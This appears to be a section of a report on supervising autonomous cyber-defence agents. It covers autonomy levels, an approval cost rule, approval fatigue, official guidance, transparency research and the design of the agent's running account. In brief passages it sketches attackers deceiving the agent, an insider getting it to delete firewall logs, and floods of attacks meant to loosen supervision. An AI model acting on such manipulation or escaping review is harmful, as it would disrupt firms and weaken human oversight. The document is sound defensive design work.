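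The experiment made vetoes look safer than they would be on a network. A wrong label did no harm before it was corrected, whereas a containment action takes effect at once. If the agent isolates the wrong laptop, the firm can reconnect it and may lose an hour of somebody's work. If the agent takes payroll offline at 02:50 and the operator reverses this at 07:00, the wage run may already have missed the bank's deadline.

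A veto also requires someone to be watching, so a firm that chooses between levels 5 and 6 is choosing what happens when nobody responds. At level 6, the agent announces what it will do and starts a countdown. If the operator is asleep, the countdown runs out and the agent acts, as it would at level 7. At level 5, the agent requests approval and does nothing until somebody answers.

### Sorting actions by risk

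Different actions call for different levels of automation. Lohn and colleagues suggest a scale like the one for self-driving cars, where the level for each action depends on its complexity and the impact of an error. Blocking a domain usually suits automation because it is simple and a mistake affects few people. Shutting down the payroll server is also simple, but a mistake would be expensive. Rebuilding the file server from a backup is both complex and risky.

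Lohn and colleagues also note that human defenders usually need approval for some actions. A junior analyst at this firm would probably have to call someone before taking payroll offline, so the firm's existing rules for staff are a reasonable place to start. They would need some tightening, because an agent could isolate two hundred computers in a minute and a junior analyst can't. Lohn and colleagues leave open whether some actions should always need a person, and whether an emergency could justify giving an agent more freedom.

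In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues for keeping people closely involved. Chismon reasons that an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, such as when malware contacts its owner, while defensive work often has no such signal and its mistakes interrupt other people's work. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that some company directors would see a defensive mistake that took down their systems as little different from an attack, except that they can't confront an attacker.

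The conclusion is broader than the argument supports. Some defensive actions have a clear result, such as whether an account has been disabled. It is much harder to tell whether disabling it stopped the intruder, but a person would have the same difficulty. Chismon's practical advice is more flexible than the conclusion. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The payroll shutdown affects only one machine and is technically reversible, but that machine is critical on payday. Chismon regards making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy as an unsolved problem, even though his own agency is building Cyber Shield.

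### A formula for autonomy

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, try to turn this kind of judgement into a number. They define an agent's autonomy, A, on a scale from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Complexity, risk and trust also run from 0 to 1, and the two λs weight complexity and risk. The result, A, corresponds to one of five levels. At Level 0 (A of about 0), analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1 (0.2–0.4), the software makes recommendations. At Level 2 (0.4–0.6), it handles routine work but waits for approval of critical actions. At Level 3 (0.7–0.8), it carries out defined tasks alone and passes exceptions to an analyst. At Level 4 (0.9–1.0), it does nearly everything, and people audit the results.

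The idea is sensible, since an agent should have less freedom when a task is complex or risky and more when it has earned trust, but the formula produces some odd results. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and trust in the overnight agent is 0.8. Isolating a laptop, with complexity and risk both at 0.2, gives A = 0.96, or Level 4. Shutting down payroll, with complexity at 0.4 and risk at the maximum of 1, gives A = 0.86. That falls in a gap between Levels 3 and 4, yet Mohsin and colleagues' example of Level 2 is a system that waits for an analyst before isolating a critical server. The payroll decision would drop to Level 2 only if trust fell to about 0.43. If trust reached 1, the agent would have complete autonomy however risky the action was.

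The formula also doesn't require the two weights to add up to 1. If both are 1, a task of maximum complexity and risk with no trust gives A = −1, which is off the scale. This would be easy to fix, but the treatment of trust would not. Mohsin and colleagues calculate trust from how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how uncertain it is. An agent could therefore gain authority by giving better explanations without making better decisions. They also define human involvement as 1 − A, which doesn't distinguish an agent that acts freely while an operator watches with a stop button from one that acts just as freely with nobody there.

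Mohsin and colleagues illustrated the framework in simulated attacks on a seaport, where a language-model assistant called CyberAlly worked with a team of defenders. The team began by checking everything the assistant produced and gave it more freedom as it proved accurate. The average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and the share of false alarms fell from 70% to 35%. These results support giving an agent authority in steps, but they don't validate the formula, because the account of the exercise includes no measured values for complexity, risk or trust.

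### Counting the cost of waiting

Neither the formula nor the other two schemes has a separate place for the harm an intruder does while the agent waits for an answer. A simple rule can include it. Suppose that an agent is about to act and can either go ahead or ask first. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, and C its cost if it is wrong. A reviewer who catches a share q of wrong actions will save q × p × C on average. But if the action was right, which has a probability of 1 − p, the intruder gains t minutes in which to do damage worth d per minute. The agent should therefore ask when:

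q × p × C > (1 − p) × d × t

The payroll server example uses the invented figures p = 0.2, C = £200,000, q = 0.7, d = £1,000 and t = 15. Asking saves £28,000 on average in avoided mistakes and costs £12,000 in delay, so the agent asks. For a laptop with C = £500 and everything else the same, asking saves only £70, so the agent acts without asking. An intruder on one laptop might do far less than £1,000 of damage a minute, but the agent should still act without asking as long as the damage is above about £6 a minute.

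Estimates like these will be rough, so it helps to know how wrong they can be before the answer changes. If the other figures stay the same, asking about payroll stops being worthwhile when the wait exceeds 35 minutes, damage exceeds about £2,300 a minute, or the chance of a mistake falls below about 10%. The wait includes the time the operator needs to understand the request, so an operator who takes 15 minutes to wake up and sign in, and another 20 to work out what has happened, has already reached the 35-minute limit.

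The rule leaves out a good deal:

- **Wrong refusals.** A reviewer can also reject a correct action. If the operator refuses one correct shutdown in ten, and each refusal leads to a breach costing £300,000, this adds £24,000 to the cost of asking. The total of £36,000 is then more than the £28,000 saved.
- **Accumulation.** The rule treats each action separately. Isolating one laptop by mistake costs £500, but isolating all 400 of the firm's computers by mistake would cost at least £200,000, as much as the payroll error. The agent therefore needs a limit on its total disruption as well as a rule for each action.
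- **Uneven damage.** An intruder who is copying files may do steady harm, but one who is about to wipe a server does almost none until the moment it happens.
- **People outside the calculation.** An employee who can't pay the rent because wages are late bears a cost that may not appear in the firm's estimate of C.
- **Other options.** The agent could cut the payroll server off from everything except the bank while it waits for an answer. A temporary measure like this may be better than either acting fully or doing nothing.

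The value of p may be the hardest to obtain. If the agent estimates it, an intruder who deceives the agent can also make it confident, and it will then fail to ask a person when review is most needed. A firm could instead estimate p from similar actions that people have reviewed, though it may have few past server shutdowns to learn from.

### Too many requests

The value of q depends partly on how many requests the operator receives. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests since midnight is likely to check the next one less carefully, a form of the automation bias described earlier. If this approval fatigue lowers q from 0.7 to 0.2, asking about payroll is no longer worthwhile, because it saves only £8,000 and the delay costs £12,000.

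On these figures, the average loss is £24,000 with an attentive reviewer, £40,000 with no reviewer and £44,000 with an inattentive one. Rather than let the agent take payroll offline by itself, the firm would do better to stop it asking about laptops, so that the operator is still paying attention when it asks about payroll. Every request uses some of the attention that later requests will need, so adding one as a precaution may make the system less safe.

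SOCs already have this problem with alerts. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them because analysts were overloaded. A permission request is harder to ignore because the agent is waiting for an answer, and the quickest way to clear the request is to approve it.

The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of fatigue. Suppose again that 20% of the proposed actions are wrong, and that reviewers never refuse a correct one. An attentive reviewer (q = 0.7) approves 86% of requests, and an inattentive one (q = 0.2) approves 96%. A firm that saw only the 96% could not tell whether it had an excellent agent or tired analysts. To find out, it could occasionally insert requests that it knows to be wrong and count how many the operators catch, as long as approving one has no effect on the real network.

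### Official guidance and the touch-points

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter than the cost rule. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to prevent them from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval. They also call for prior approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as when resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

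That last recommendation is a good reason not to let an agent supply its own value of p, because the agent would then in effect decide when to ask. Other parts of the guidance, which covers agents in general, fit cyber defence less well. An agent that can disable accounts across a company is not doing low-risk work. The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. This is usually safe for an agent that approves invoices, since the worst result is a late payment. But if a defence agent stops halfway through containment, the intruder may still have a working account and know that they have been detected.

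The NCSC issued its own interim guidance in August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, lists human oversight and the ability to halt an agent quickly among the subjects the guidance covers. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the NCSC asks organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose technical controls. Heaton's summary appears to put an agent that needs approval for each step under "human on the loop", although many people would call that "in the loop", and it fits the definition of that term given earlier. An operator who wants to know what an agent may do should therefore ask for a list of permitted actions rather than rely on the label.

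Touch-points are the moments when a person must decide, approve, supply knowledge or take over. Six kinds are likely in an engagement like the overnight one.

| Touch-point | What the person settles | Overnight example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Which systems the agent may touch and what it may do alone | It may isolate laptops but not servers |
| A disruptive or irreversible action | Whether the benefit justifies the harm | Taking payroll offline |
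| Leaving the agreed scope | Whether to extend the agent's authority | The trail leads into a supplier's system |
| A question of local knowledge | A fact that the logs do not contain | Whether a payroll clerk is really working at 02:00 |
| Suspected deception | Whether to keep relying on the evidence | The file server's log has a gap |
| Closure | Whether the engagement is over and who deals with what remains | One laptop is still missing |

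Setting the scope is the only one of these that people can do while no intruder is on the network, so it deserves more care than it probably gets. The scope should cover whose instructions the agent accepts as well as which systems it may touch. The Five Eyes guidance describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad access to company computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

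Of the agent's requests to people, questions about local knowledge often take the least effort to answer. For example, the agent may see that a clerk's account opened the wage files at 02:00 but be unable to tell whether this was the intruder or somebody finishing the payroll late. One telephone call to the clerk could settle it. The agent should send such a question to the person who knows the answer, who may not be the operator, and should not use contact details that the intruder could have changed.

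Suspected deception needs a person for a different reason. If the agent has been reading false records, more analysis of the same records may only make it more confident. A person can look for evidence outside those records, for example by asking an engineer to inspect the file server directly. The intruder may fool the person too, but has to deceive two observers who use different sources.

The decision to close an incident is easy to overlook because the alerts have stopped by then. The intruder may have gone, or may be waiting for the defenders to relax. Chismon had this kind of case in mind, in which defensive work has no clear signal of success. The agent can report what it has checked, but someone at the firm has to accept the remaining risk and decide who will look for the missing laptop.

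### The case for looser supervision

Official guidance gives more attention to the harm an agent might do by acting than to the harm an intruder might do while the agent waits. People who favour looser supervision emphasise the harm from waiting. If an intruder moves beyond the first system in 29 minutes and an operator takes 15 minutes to answer each request, two consecutive requests use up all the time available. In the drone experiment, veto mode was about as accurate as consent mode overall, so for actions that a firm can easily reverse, checking afterwards may provide much of the benefit of review without the delay. The payroll figures also show that requiring approval from someone too tired to judge can be worse than requiring none.

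The US Army has considered this argument for wartime. On 27 April 2026, it brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise called AI TTX 2.0. In the scenario, set during an Indo-Pacific crisis in 2027, an enemy uses AI to launch repeated attacks that adapt to the Army's defences faster than people can respond. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the Army came away wanting a "risk continuum", a policy for when agents may act with less supervision. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime."

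The cost rule shows why this could be reasonable. If an attack raises the damage from delay to £5,000 a minute, waiting 15 minutes for approval of the payroll shutdown costs £60,000 on average, more than twice what the reviewer saves. Waiting is then the more expensive mistake, even though the firm is no more willing to accept mistakes than before. A hospital might reach the same conclusion in peacetime about ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays a ransom.

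The exercise didn't test whether looser supervision works. Breaking Defense describes it as a seminar in which each executive offered suggestions and then took questions, and it produced no definitive answers. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) lists Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike among the participants. The companies taking part have an interest in selling such tools. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points to follow up, none of which was a product. The Army planned to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

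By October, the Army had not loosened supervision much. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) quotes Eubank describing all of the command's work with agents as "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. Eubank reported that one agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. That is a strong reason to use agents for analysis, but it does little to settle whether they should cut off servers without asking. Each team of agents also checks in with its human team daily. If that were their only contact, supervision would be much looser than "in the loop" usually means.

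A wartime setting has a weakness that Pugh's question doesn't address. The attack that makes delay more expensive may also make the agent's mistakes more likely, because a capable enemy will try to mislead it. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the £5,000 example, asking saves £70,000 and costs £37,500, so the agent should ask after all. An enemy could also launch a flood of noisy attacks to push the defence into this less supervised setting, then trick the agent into shutting down the systems the enemy wanted to disable. A firm that adopts such a setting should therefore limit how much the agent can disrupt while it lasts, set a time for it to end, and have a person switch it on.

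## What the running account should contain

The running account is a report, updated by the agent as it works, on the state and results of an engagement. In the overnight case, it has to include enough information for the operator to answer the request about the payroll server.

### The agent transparency model

Researchers who study what an agent should report usually call their subject transparency, meaning how far a system shows its actions, reasons, expectations and uncertainty. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model for the US Army Research Laboratory that later experiments have often used. They worked out what an agent would need to show a person to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

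Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

In the overnight case, a level 1 report would include the agent's proposal to take payroll offline. Level 2 would add that one of the stolen accounts had access to payroll, and that a session opened before the agent disabled the account could still be active. Level 3 would add that a shutdown should keep the intruder away from the wage files but may delay the wages, and that the agent can't tell whether the intruder has tried to reach them.

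In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but an agent can report at one level and skip another. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to increase trust, since a display that reveals an agent is unreliable should make people trust it less. The aim is for people to accept the agent's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so a test of a display has to measure both. They did expect a fuller display to increase workload, because it gives people more to read.

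### Testing how much to show

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with college students who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. Before each mission, a student monitored the vehicles and read four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant. The agent then recommended one of two plans. The student considered what the commander wanted and the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, then either followed the recommendation or chose the other plan.

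The simplest display showed only the plan. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, in text and a chart of the factors it had weighed. The fullest also showed uncertainty, for example with a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed this experiment and four others for Australia's defence science agency. Adding reasons raised the rate at which students accepted correct advice by 11%, to 87%. Adding uncertainty brought it to 89%, which was not a reliable improvement. Uncertainty may have helped more when the agent was wrong. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model, students were best at telling good advice from bad with the fullest display. Neither their response times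 nor their self-rated workload increased, contrary to what Chen and colleagues expected.

When another team repeated the study with a slightly different screen and separated the agent's predictions from its uncertainty, participants again performed best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but they took longer to respond. The delay would matter little to an operator who needs fifteen minutes to wake up and sign in, but more to an analyst with forty requests to answer.

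### When more detail made things worse

Julia Wright and colleagues found a less encouraging result in two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. One version only announced the recommendation. Another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The most detailed version also gave the age of the information, such as "1 hour".

In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Giving them a reason for the recommendation made them less likely to accept bad recommendations without thought, and they chose better routes with no increase in workload. When the age of the information was added, participants performed about as badly as those who had received no reason, and they trusted the agent more. A likely explanation is that the age was ambiguous, since an hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog has cleared or has had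 time to thicken.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons then helped little and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. What an agent should explain may therefore depend on what the operator already knows.

The result about age is a problem for cyber defence, where an account without times would be dangerous. A laptop that was isolated at 02:20 may not be isolated at 02:50. But the account can at least make clear what each time refers to. "Isolated, last checked at 02:48" is much harder to misread than "Isolated, 02:48", where 02:48 could be the time of the command, the result or the report.

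Results from other studies also differ on whether showing uncertainty helps. In an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers, people understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its behaviour better when it displayed its predictions, but gained nothing more from seeing its uncertainty. In a study of software that classified targets, information about uncertainty improved accuracy but slowed decisions and increased workload. Bhaskara concluded that showing an agent's reasons generally helped, that further detail sometimes did harm, and that the five studies did not settle how much to show. Only one of the five measured situation awareness.

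Reasons can also persuade people without making their decisions more accurate. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed a route planner's advice twice as often once they could see the reason for a proposed change to a drone's route. That helps only if the planner is right. For the payroll request, the agent should give a reason the operator can check, such as the name of the account and what it can reach, rather than a general statement that payroll is at risk.

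### What each side must see, predict and direct

The original transparency model describes what an agent shows a person, but the agent also needs information from people. Coactive design, a method that Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed for robots that work closely with humans, covers both directions. A designer divides a job into steps and asks who could perform each one, who could help, and what they would need from each other. The answers determine what each party must be able to see, predict and direct.

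Ending the intruder's access to the file server is one such step.

| | The operator needs | The agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| See | That the server has not answered the command | That an engineer has unplugged the server by hand |
| Predict | Whether the agent will try again, and when | Whether anyone plans to restart the server |
| Direct | A way to stop further attempts, for example to preserve evidence | A way to ask someone to inspect the server |

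The running account needs to include people's actions as well as the agent's. If an engineer unplugs a server and nobody tells the agent, the agent may report the lost connection as the intruder's work.

The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018) turns this kind of research into requirements that engineers can build to. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues wrote it for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The guide requires an automated system to report its goals, status, actions, progress and difficulties, along with its predictions and their uncertainty. The system must also draw attention to failures, show when it last updated its information, and let the operator redirect or stop it.

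The guide also requires a system to disclose relevant information that it did not consider when making a recommendation. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a cockpit assistant that suggests a flight path and tells the pilot that it ignored the wind. A defence agent might have to disclose that it proposed the payroll shutdown without considering when the bank needs the wages.

An account that met every requirement in the guide at full length would probably overwhelm its reader. McDermott and colleagues expect designers to select and adapt the requirements for each system, and they ask for displays that people can scan quickly without mental calculation.

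### Sent, completed and confirmed

The account should distinguish between actions that have been sent, completed and confirmed, because "done" could mean any of the three. An action is *sent* when the agent has issued the command, *completed* when the receiving system reports that the command ran without an error, and *confirmed* when a check of the affected system finds the intended result.

For example, when the agent disables an account, the company's central user directory may accept the command at once, which completes the action. But a large company keeps several copies of its directory, and a copy that has not yet received the change may still let the intruder sign in. The action is confirmed only when the agent has checked that the account no longer works. On the file server, the agent sent the command to end the intruder's sessions but received no reply, so that action does not yet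 count even as complete.

Builders of simulated networks also allow for missing evidence. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) explains that CybORG, the training gym used in the CAGE challenges, reports the result of each action to the agent as successful, unsuccessful or "unknown". An account that recorded only success or failure would misclassify the file server.

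Each failure needs its own entry, with the cause, because the cause determines what to do next. The agent failed to isolate the third laptop because the laptop was offline, so the agent can try again when it reconnects. If the agent had lacked permission to isolate the laptop, trying again would be useless and a person would have to step in.

### Why a count of actions does not show progress

Five of the agent's seven actions are confirmed, but this 71% success rate does not measure how much of the intruder's access the agent has removed. The count gives a blocked domain the same weight as a file server full of company documents. It also depends on how the agent divides its work, since an agent that disabled both accounts with one command would have taken six actions instead of seven.

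The success rate can rise without any reduction in the intruder's access. If the intruder keeps signing back in, as in the earlier camouflage example, ten more confirmed session endings would raise the rate to 88% (15 of 17 actions).

A single performance score can similarly hide what went wrong. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes the scoring in the fourth CAGE challenge, where a defending agent starts at zero and loses points when ordinary users cannot work, when they use a service that the attacker has compromised, and when the attacker disrupts the network. A defender that locks out users could therefore get the same score as one that lets the attacker in.

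Some researchers examine the behaviour behind an agent's score. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, 2025) tracked events in simulated attacks to work out which defensive actions had any effect. Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah (*CybORGView*, 2026) built a tool that lets non-specialists examine an agent's behaviour. It charts the order and frequency of the agent's actions, which can expose an agent that keeps repeating one of them. For any step of a simulated attack, it also shows the network as the agent perceived it next to the network's true state, so a user can see, for instance, that the agent treated a machine as clean while the attacker controlled it.

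CybORGView works only after training has finished, and Tholl and colleagues report no trial of whether it helps people make better judgements. It also relies on the true state of the network, which is available in a simulator but never in a real SOC. An operator at 02:50 sees only the agent's picture of the network, so the account has to show where that picture may be wrong.

### What SOC staff look for in a report

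SOCs already write reports on security alerts, and their staff have firm views about them. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) sets out eleven criteria for a good report, based on interviews with 15 practitioners from eight organisations and a review of 13 published guidelines. Most of the organisations had no written criteria, but experienced staff tended to look for the same things.

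They wanted a clear conclusion about whether the alert is genuine, how urgent it is, and why. They wanted next steps in order of priority, with the essential ones marked, and an explanation of how the incident affects the business. They also wanted to be able to trace each conclusion to its evidence, and to see where the investigation stopped and someone else's responsibility began.

Several analysts complained about reports that list data without interpreting it. "SOC reports often just list IP addresses that communicated," said one with 17 years' experience, who then had to find out where those machines were and what they did. An agent's list of seven actions could create similar extra work.

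Okada and colleagues turned the criteria into a checklist. One item is whether the reader can realistically carry out the checks requested in the report. An agent that asks an operator at home to inspect a server room at 03:00 would fail that item.

The interviews show what practitioners want, but not whether such reports lead to better decisions. The participants were also describing finished reports on alerts, whose readers have more time than the operator does. Even experts can disagree about whether a report meets the criteria. Okada and colleagues accepted the checklist after two experts applied it to ten real reports and agreed on just over 60% of the items.

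### The fields of the account

Transparency research and the practitioners' criteria suggest that the running account of a cyber engagement should have eight fields. Two of them, the state of each action and the failures, follow from the distinctions above, but the other six need some explanation.

**The goal** should be specific enough that someone can tell whether the agent has met it. "Respond to the incident" is too vague, but "End the intruder's access without missing the wage run" is specific enough and also shows why the payroll decision is difficult.

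The running account should include a list of the machines, sessions and accounts the intruder may still hold, with the evidence for each. This list is the best measure of progress because the engagement can't end until it is empty. It may grow even when the agent is doing well, since a good investigation often finds that an intruder got further than anyone thought.

The account should record **side effects on users**, meaning which people and services the agent's own actions have disrupted. Operators will need this to explain, for example, why someone can't sign in.

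The account should include **how to undo each change**, how long the reversal takes, and when it stops being useful. For example, if the bank needs the wage file by 06:30 and the payroll server takes 40 minutes to restart, a firm that has taken payroll offline has to begin the restart by 05:50. After that it can still bring the server back, but the wages will be late.

The account should state **what is unknown**, distinguishing between cases where the agent looked and found nothing, has not looked yet, or has no means of looking. All three can appear as "no sign of the intruder", but only the first is evidence that the intruder is absent, and even then the intruder may have altered the records.

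**The next decision** should come with the agent's recommendation, a reason, a deadline, and what will happen if nobody answers. For payroll, a deadline of 03:20 would fall just before the 72-minute mark in the FBI guide. That mark is only a planning figure, because this intruder may be faster or slower.

### Two messages about the same night

The agent could send either of the following messages at 02:50. The first lists activity:

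> The agent is responding to an incident. It has analysed 41,200 log entries and tried to isolate 3 laptops, disable 2 accounts, block 1 domain and terminate 1 session. Of these 7 actions, 5 succeeded. The threat level is high. The agent recommends taking the payroll server offline next. Do you approve or refuse?

The second is meant to orient the operator:

> A decision is needed by 03:20 on whether to take the payroll server offline, which the agent recommends as a precaution. Payroll stays online if nobody answers. One stolen account had access to payroll, and a session opened before the agent disabled the account could still be active. The goal is to end the intruder's access without missing the bank's 06:30 deadline for wages. The intruder may still have access to the file server, which has not replied to the command to end sessions sent at 02:41. The agent failed to isolate one laptop,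 which is offline, and will try again when it reconnects. The last check, at 02:48, confirmed that two laptops were isolated, two accounts were disabled and one domain was blocked. Two people cannot sign in, and two laptops have no network connection. Each confirmed change would take about 5 minutes to undo. Payroll would take 40 minutes, so a restart must begin by 05:50. It is not known whether the intruder reached payroll, because the agent cannot read its sign-in log. It is also not known whether the intruder copied files. The file server's log has a gap from 02:22 to 02:31.

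Everything in the activity message is true, but it leaves the operator to fill in most of the fields by guesswork.

| Field | What the activity message offers | What the operator may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing | The incident will be over once all seven actions succeed |
| Intruder's remaining access | A "high" threat level | The danger is at payroll, the only system the message names |
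| State of each action | One success rate | The intrusion is mostly contained |
| Failures | Two, without names or causes | Both actions failed, and for similar reasons |
| Side effects | Nothing | Nobody has lost access to anything |
| Undoing changes | Nothing | Payroll is as easy to restore as a laptop |
| Unknowns | Nothing | The agent found the intruder on the payroll server |
| Next decision | A choice with no reason or deadline | The only options are to approve at once or refuse |

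In the row on failures, the activity message combines the laptop and the file server into a single count of unsuccessful actions. The action on the laptop is known to have failed, but the intruder can't use the laptop to reach the network while it stays offline. The result on the file server is unknown, and the intruder may be copying documents from it at that moment. The file server is probably the most urgent problem of the night, yet the activity message doesn't name it.

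The orienting message is several times longer, so it puts the decision first for an operator who reads only the opening lines. No experiment has compared these two messages, and the studies of vehicles and convoys support the longer one only indirectly. Its main practical advantage is the last entry, which concerns payroll's sign-in log. The agent can't read that log, but the operator may be able to, and a few minutes with it could show whether the shutdown is necessary.

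## When to update the operator, and how to catch up after an absence

The agent needs rules for when to send updates as well as a good running account, because the account only helps an operator who has read it. Each message takes the operator's attention away from other work, but the longer the agent goes without sending one, the more outdated the operator's picture of the engagement becomes.

### The cost of interruptions and of silence

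An interruption takes up more time than reading the message does, because people have to find their place again afterwards. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) cites a study in which supervisors failed to return to their previous task after almost half of their interruptions. It also cites research in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks, where people's minds tend to wander, and reduced it on complex ones. A message is therefore probably more disruptive to an analyst in the middle of an investigation than to one watching a quiet screen.

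The effects of an absence also depend on the task. *Measuring the after effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) reports experiments with interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes. On a monitoring task, the harm did not increase linearly with the length of the interruption. There may be a threshold, which is lower when the situation changes quickly. In a simulation of air traffic control, *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks* found that rehearsing the task made little difference to how people recovered, and suggests that most of the delay comes from adjusting to a changed scene. A returning operator may therefore need to know what has changed more than what they were doing when they left.

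### Fixed intervals, events and displays

The simplest rule is to report at fixed intervals, such as every ten minutes. The operator knows when to expect news, and a missing report is a warning that the agent has stopped or lost its connection. But at that interval the operator learns of an event five minutes late on average, and on a quiet night most reports will contain nothing new.

The best interval depends on how often important things happen. Suppose that each report costs *c* pounds in lost attention, *r* important events happen per hour, and each minute that the operator doesn't know about an event costs *d* pounds. If the agent reports every *T* minutes, the hourly cost is:

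60c / T + r × d × T / 2

The cost is lowest when T = √(120c / (r × d)). With invented figures of c = £10 and d = £50, the agent should report every 20 minutes if an important event happens about once in 17 hours, but every two minutes if six happen in an hour. An intruder can quickly make a quiet network busy, so any fixed interval will be wrong for part of the night.

Event-triggered updates automatically adjust to the pace of the engagement. Their main weakness is that the operator can't tell whether silence means that nothing has happened or that the agent has stopped working. To solve this, the agent can send a small signal, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals to another program, which alerts the operator only if the signal stops. The updates will still miss any event the agent doesn't recognise, which a heartbeat can't fix.

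A display that operators check when they choose doesn't interrupt them, but they have to remember to look at it. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, recommend a compromise in which the software adds each change to a table at the edge of the operator's view, perhaps with a quiet sound. They criticise pop-up windows for covering the main display and interrupting the operator even for trivial messages.

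These methods work best together. The agent can keep the display current, interrupt the operator for a few kinds of event, and save the rest for a summary at a convenient point, such as the end of a shift.

### What alert fatigue costs

SOCs have long received too many messages. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) define alert fatigue by three measurable signs: analysts leave too many alerts undecided, classify too many harmless alerts as malicious, or lose too much accuracy over a shift. Each SOC has to set its own limits for these signs. A firm could measure the same things for an agent's updates, for example by counting how many nobody opens.

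Alert volumes vary too much for any single figure to be typical. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language model use in SOCs, gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and nearly 1,000 in the largest environments, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. An organisation's size and its detection software settings explain some of the difference.

Very few alerts come from successful attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the network alerts in one working SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. Ndichu and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of the daily alerts there were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a team that receives 1,000 alerts a day would see one from a true attack about every ten days. The rate may be very different in other SOCs.

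Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one event in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of harmless events. In a million events, it will raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 99% of its alerts will be false. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on analysts, reports that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%. It cites research showing that people perform worse under these conditions, but notes that few quantitative experiments have tested cyber analysts.

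Analysts cope by silencing whole categories of alert, skimming for the ones marked severe, and relying too much on the software's severity scores. Ndichu and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker can exploit the resulting blind spots. The blind spots may also last, since *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that rules for suppressing false positives accumulate and persist. So if an operator mutes some of an agent's updates on a busy night, the setting should expire automatically.

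An agent's updates should be more useful than raw alerts because the agent has already done some investigating. But if it sends one for every command, check and retry, operators will probably start to treat them like alerts.

### What should interrupt the operator

An update is worth interrupting the operator for if they could do something useful about it now that would be harder later. Touch-points usually meet this test. So do failed or unconfirmed actions that may leave the intruder with access, and new evidence about which machines or accounts the intruder controls.

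| Event in the overnight case | Interrupt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants to take payroll offline | Yes | It can't act without an answer |
| The file server has not replied for five minutes | Yes | The intruder may be reading files, and an engineer could unplug the server |
| A stolen account turns out to have access to payroll | Yes | The intruder may have reached more than the agent thought |
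| A laptop is offline, so the agent can't isolate it | No | The intruder can't use it for now, and the agent will try again |
| A check confirms that an account is disabled | No | Everything went as expected |

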